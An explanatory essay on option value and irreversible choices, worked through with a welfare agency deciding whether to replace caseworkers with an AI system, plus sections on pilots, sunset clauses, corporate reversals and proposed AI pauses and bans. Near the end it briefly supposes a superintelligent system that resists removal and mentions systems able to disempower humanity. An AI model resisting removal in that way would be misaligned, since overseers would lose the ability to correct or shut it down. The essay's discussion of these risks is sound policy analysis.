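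Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies the same reasoning to firms. Suppose a firm can pay $1,600 for a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth 200 + 200/0.1 − 1,600 = $600 on average, so by an ordinary calculation the firm should build. But if it waits a year, it can build only if the price rises. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (300 + 300/0.1 − 1,600)/1.1, or about $773, even though the firm loses a year's sales. Fisher shows that this theory and the environmental one are formally equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision-maker will learn something and can still act on it.

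Suppose the agency's officials see a 0.4 chance that the public will shift to the later standard, under which Replace scores 2, and a 0.6 chance that it will keep its current standard, under which Replace scores 10. Under either standard, Keep scores 6. If the shift happens, the later standard gets full weight. Waiting means keeping the caseworkers until the officials know which standard the public will hold, and slower service in the meantime subtracts 1 point.

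| Option | No shift (0.6) | Shift (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace now | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Keep for good | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Wait, then choose | 9 | 5 | 7.4 |

Without the cost, waiting would be worth 8.4, so the option value is 8.4 − 6.8 = 1.6. Subtracting the cost of 1 leaves a gain of 0.6.

The gain from waiting depends on how accurately a trial and a survey predict the public's later standard. If they were right only 80 per cent of the time, the option value would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and waiting would lose more than it gained. With these figures, the prediction has to be right at least 85 per cent of the time to justify waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce ignorance.

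There is little evidence about how large option value is. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified conserving more land, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the implied cost of committing immediately, instead of taking a year to learn more, was over 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay.

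### Why waiting depends on the weight of later values

The 7.4 for waiting assumes that the later standard gets full weight if the shift happens. If it gets only a fraction w of that weight, Replace now is worth 10 − 0.4 × 8w = 10 − 3.2w. Waiting is still worth 7.4 if w is above 0.5, because officials who learned of a shift would choose Keep. So waiting beats Replace now only when w is more than 2.6/3.2 = 0.8125. If w is below 0.5, the officials would choose Replace whatever they learned, so waiting would lose a point without changing their decision.

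Officials who say it is wise to keep options open still have to decide how to weigh later values. Waiting protects the later public from a loss, but that is a reason to wait only if today's officials care about the loss.

But they may be unsure how much authority the later standard deserves, and expect to understand this better in a few years. Suppose they think it is equally likely to deserve all the weight or none, and that they will learn which if they wait. Replacing now is then worth 8.4 and waiting is worth 8.2. The prospect of better arguments adds 0.8 to the value of waiting, which is not quite enough to make up for what is lost by delaying.

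These calculations also assume that later officials will use the same weights as today's officials, but they are more likely to follow the public of their own time. If the shift happens, they will choose Keep, which is worth 6, over Replace, which today's officials value at 10 − 8w. Leaving them the choice is therefore worth 0.4 × (6 − 10 + 8w) = 3.2w − 1.6 to today's officials, before subtracting any losses from delay.

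| Future weight (w) | Value to today's officials of leaving the choice open |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.6 |
| 0.25 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 |

Officials who give the later standard no weight would sacrifice up to 1.6 points to stop anyone from undoing Replace. They might accept a worse contract because it has a ruinous exit fee, or close the school that trains caseworkers. Parfit's young nobleman had the same motive when he signed away his estates. Similarly, the economists Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson argued in 1989 that a conservative government expecting a bigger-spending successor may run up debt to limit the successor's spending.

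So the people who are surest of their present values have the least reason to wait and the most reason to make their choice permanent. This is a good argument for having parliament or a court, rather than the officials who favour Replace, decide how reversible the contract must be.

Values might also shift in Replace's favour. If there is a 0.2 chance that the public will come to give it a 2 and a 0.2 chance that it will come to give it an 18, its average score remains 10. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 18 − 1 = 9.8, so the officials should go ahead. The option value is 0.8, which is less than the 1 point lost by waiting.

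Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, reach a stronger result for a resource in fixed supply, such as oil. Later generations may value it more or less than we do. If the possible increase and decrease balance out, the best rate of use is the same as if preferences would never change. This is because, in their basic model, a change in preferences multiplies the value of all consumption by the same factor, so later people would spread the remaining oil over time in the same way either way. The agency's case differs because learning of a shift could reverse the choice between Replace and Keep.

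Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004), in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, find that caution can also depend on how impatient a society is, how quickly its environment recovers and when preferences will change. If the date of the change is known and distant, the best plan at first hardly differs from the one for a society whose values won't change, and it diverges only as the date approaches. That is reassuring for a country that can adjust its pollution a little every year, but an agency that has dismissed its whole staff can't adjust so gradually.

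### Choosing the smallest possible regret

Nobody can be sure that the chance of a shift is 0.4 and not 0.2. *Minimax regret*, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, doesn't require probabilities. For each possible future, the decision-maker works out how far each option falls short of the best option for that future. Regret here means this shortfall, whether or not anyone later wishes they had chosen differently. The decision-maker then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

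| Option | Regret if no shift | Regret if shift | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace now | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Keep for good | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait, then choose | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule clearly favours waiting, but its main weakness is that it ignores probabilities. It would favour waiting, and so leave claimants with slower service, even if the chance of a shift were one in a million.

Adding a third option that nobody would choose can also change how the rule ranks the other two. Without the option of waiting, Replace and Keep tie, each with a largest regret of 4. Suppose there is also a plan to double the number of caseworkers, which scores 0 by today's standard and 10 by the later one. If the shift happens, the best available score is now 10 instead of 6, so Replace's largest regret rises to 8. Keep's is still 4, and the new plan's is 10. The rule now ranks Keep above Replace, although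 neither option's scores have changed.

Using the rule also requires deciding how to weigh later values. The shortfall of 4 for Replace after a shift again assumes that the later standard gets full weight. With a weight of w, the shortfall is 8w − 4, and Replace has a smaller maximum regret than waiting whenever w is below 0.625.

When probabilities are uncertain, a better approach is to find the range in which each option has the highest expected value. If the later standard has full weight and the chance of a shift is q, Replace now is worth 10 − 8q and waiting is worth 9 − 4q. Waiting is best when q is between 0.25 and 0.75, so officials who disagree about whether the chance is 30 or 60 per cent can still agree to wait.

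### What delay costs

If the caseworkers wrongly refuse 200 more people a year than the AI system would, as in the earlier example, each year of waiting harms another 200 people. A better decision five years from now won't help them pay this year's rent, so an official who treats waiting as neutral overlooks them.

The loss from waiting also grows with time. If the officials give full weight to the later standard, perfect information is worth at most 1.6 points. If each year of delay loses 0.2 points, they can't justify waiting more than eight years, but the shift they are worried about may take ten. Waiting makes sense only if most of the useful evidence arrives early. That evidence may not arrive at all while the caseworkers remain, because people might come to value a hearing only after losing it.

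Whether delay makes sense also depends on what others do. A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but did not slow the spread of its technology by much. If a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, waiting may forgo the benefits without preventing the harm. A welfare agency, though, could benefit when other agencies deploy first, because it can watch how their claimants react. But if every agency waits for another to go first, none will learn anything.

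Delay can itself have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, where governments that postpone action to avoid wasting money may allow warming that nobody can undo. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some safeguards, such as agreements to share power, will be feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly speeds up research. But more time can also improve a decision. They quote Robert F. Kennedy's view that the United States would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had had to decide within a day, rather than over nearly two weeks.

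People may also regret having waited. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found in the 1990s that people tend to regret their actions more in the short term but, looking back over their lives, more often regret what they failed to do. Claimants seldom learn what the option officials rejected would have done for them, so officials should count wrongful refusals under both options rather than rely on complaints.

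### Binding later majorities

People can want to make a decision hard to reverse without being selfish or arrogant. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon its protection of human dignity, and many other constitutions require large majorities for changes to basic rights. One traditional defence compares a nation to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A calm majority knows that a frightened one may want to imprison its critics, so it limits the majority's power in advance.

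The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected in the 1990s to the comparison between constitutions and Ulysses. He argued that later majorities have often thought about a right and sincerely disagree about what it requires, as people do about free speech, rather than acting out of fear or temptation. Jon Elster, who had done much to popularise the comparison, also came to doubt it. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he emphasised that the people who write constitutions often want to bind others, not themselves.

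Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not control it after death. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions, bribery and other obstacles can stop a majority from using it.

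Madison replied that some debts, such as those from a war of independence, benefit later generations, who can fairly help pay them. He also feared that if all laws expired together, people would not know what they owned and would fight over everything at once. The political theorist Stephen Holmes later added that some fixed rules give a majority power it would otherwise lack. For example, people who had to renegotiate the election rules before every election would find it hard to govern themselves.

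Holmes's point helps to separate commitments that protect later people's ability to choose from those that merely impose an earlier choice, such as a thirty-year contract for Replace. A lasting right to vote, or to challenge a refusal in court, protects that ability because it helps claimants oppose a policy they dislike. A constitutional right to a human hearing is harder to classify, because it would help claimants contest decisions but would also stop a later public that was happy with the AI system from spending the money for hearings on something else. An ordinary law that parliament could change after a year's notice would give claimants much of the same protection while binding later people less.

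### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study adoption when society learns about a technology's risks over time. They find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically speeding up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

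The economist Joshua Gans disputes the assumption about how society learns. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his argument that some harms, such as disruption to education, are hard to assess until AI is in real use. Delay then postpones both the benefits and the discovery of the harms, so the need to learn is a reason to adopt AI sooner. Gans's paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) adds that this case is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. The agency can't easily reverse Replace, which disbands the staff, so Gans's argument supports that option much less than it supports giving the AI system some of the claims.

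Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both ways of learning. In their model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down, while a regulator worries that the company will gain more or suffer less than everyone else. They propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns, and that it is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

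For the agency, a speed limit might allow the AI system to decide 5 per cent of claims in the first year and 15 per cent in the second, but only if audits and interviews with refused claimants went well. The proof assumes that the regulator learns about the technology while its aims stay the same, but a later government with different values could remove the cap. An earlier proposal, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), combines a tax on risky research with a fixed quota on experiments, and compares this to the regulatory sandboxes in which companies test products under supervision.

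### Pilots that keep a way back

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying an AI system, piloting it and waiting. In its model, a firm's revenue equals its skill with AI multiplied by the quality of the technology it uses. A pilot brings in no revenue but improves the firm's skill, and the firm can still decide later whether to deploy.

Suppose skill and quality are both 1 today, quality will be either 1 or 3 next year with equal probability, and deployment costs 1.5. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.75, since the firm will deploy only if the technology improves. A pilot that costs 0.2 and raises skill to 1.5 is worth 0.5 × (1.5 × 3 − 1.5) − 0.2 = 1.3. Deploying today is worth 0.5 plus the share of next year's expected improvement of 1 that the installed system can use. Deploying today is therefore worth more than the pilot if the system is easy to upgrade and the share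 is 0.9, for a total of 1.4, but less than the pilot if the share is 0.3, for a total of 0.8.

Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, leaves out competition between firms. In Tewari's model, learning also means gaining skill, and being able to switch AI models doesn't bring back a caseworker. To learn about the public's values from a pilot, the agency has to let some claimants live without hearings long enough to find out whether they miss them. It can't learn this from a trial that sends every difficult case to a human. The agency could instead run the full system in two towns for five years, with caseworkers nearby who could step in if it went badly. That would be unfair to the claimants in those towns if the agency already had good reason to think they would suffer.

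To keep a pilot from becoming a permanent service by default, the agency should say beforehand what results would end it, and keep the staff needed to shut it down.

Keeping some staff can be better than waiting. Suppose the agency adopts the AI system but keeps a fifth of its caseworkers and its training programme, which lowers the value of the outcome by 0.5 points. If the public's values shift, the agency can rebuild the old service, losing one more point. With the later standard at full weight, this option is worth 0.6 × 9.5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 7.5, slightly more than the 7.4 for waiting, and claimants get the faster service now. But if rebuilding loses 3 points instead of one, the total falls to 6.7, less than for Replace with no way back. An agency that keeps staff for this purpose needs to check, perhaps with a yearly exercise, that it could rebuild the old service.

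Manuals and recordings probably can't replace the retained staff. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, distinguishes familiarity with a particular system, which a newcomer can eventually acquire, from knowledge that arises only in dealing with a particular person. An oncologist may learn what a patient means by "quality of life" only by talking to the family, and a caseworker may learn why a claimant missed an appointment only through a similar conversation. If so, the remaining caseworkers need to keep hearing real claims. Li also argues that systems that maximise expected value will tend to commit too early. That happens if the designer leaves waiting off the list of options, but in the agency's example waiting had the highest expected value.

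A *sunset clause* ends a law or contract on a set date unless someone renews it. It applies Jefferson's idea to one decision at a time, which avoids Madison's worry about everything expiring together. Supporters of Replace would need a majority to continue it, rather than opponents needing one to end it. But the clause does little if the agency has no caseworkers left by that date, because parliament would then have to renew the contract or stop paying claims. The United States Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and then extended them repeatedly, though some lapsed in 2020.

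### Two employers that changed their minds

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, and let the workers choose whether to stay in their roles, move to other roles or leave.

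The reversal was easy because it came within weeks, when the bank still knew who its experienced workers were and could offer them their jobs back. The reversal also depended on someone with the standing to challenge the bank's figures. The union had that standing, but an individual customer would not.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer to change course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered as a result. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible hours so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant and didn't restore its old workforce, so the reversal was only partial.

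Neither case shows a public changing its values. The bank made a factual mistake about how much work remained. Klarna's case is closer to the agency's, since its chief executive came to weigh quality against cost differently, but its customers had presumably wanted good service all along. Klarna also had a commercial reason to listen to its customers because they could pay some other way, whereas people who depend on a welfare agency can't take their claims elsewhere.

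### Pauses and bans

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No noticeable pause followed, according to a guest feature in Business & Finance. The letter was not binding, and a laboratory that paused alone would have fallen behind the others.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the United States in September 2026, would instead use the law to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development temporarily. The ban would cover systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to disempower humanity. The pause would last until a new federal agency was running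 and had set clear safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

The pause resembles the agency's decision to wait, except that it would end when an institution was ready, not when anyone had learned a particular fact. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model offers some support for the pause, because slowing a technology can also give people time to build safeguards. But the pause has no final date, so a government that never finished the rules, or didn't want to, could prolong it indefinitely and deprive people of benefits the whole time. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises a different concern, arguing that a public backlash against a new technology often ends in legal restrictions, and that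 badly designed ones tend to favour established companies.

Option value supports the permanent ban less directly. In the OECD chapter's forest example, waiting is always better than promising to preserve the forest for ever, as long as people might later have good reason to clear it. By that reasoning, a pause should be better than a permanent ban. But a later Congress can repeal the ban, whereas people may not be able to remove a superintelligent system that resists them. The ban would therefore leave more options open than its name suggests, though repeal could be slow.

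Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI researcher who supports the bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". That uncertainty makes waiting more valuable if waiting will help people find out which it will be. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who also supports the bill, expects the present path to lead most likely to an existential catastrophe. Predicted regret would be a poor measure of that danger, because if everyone died, nobody would be left to regret the choice.
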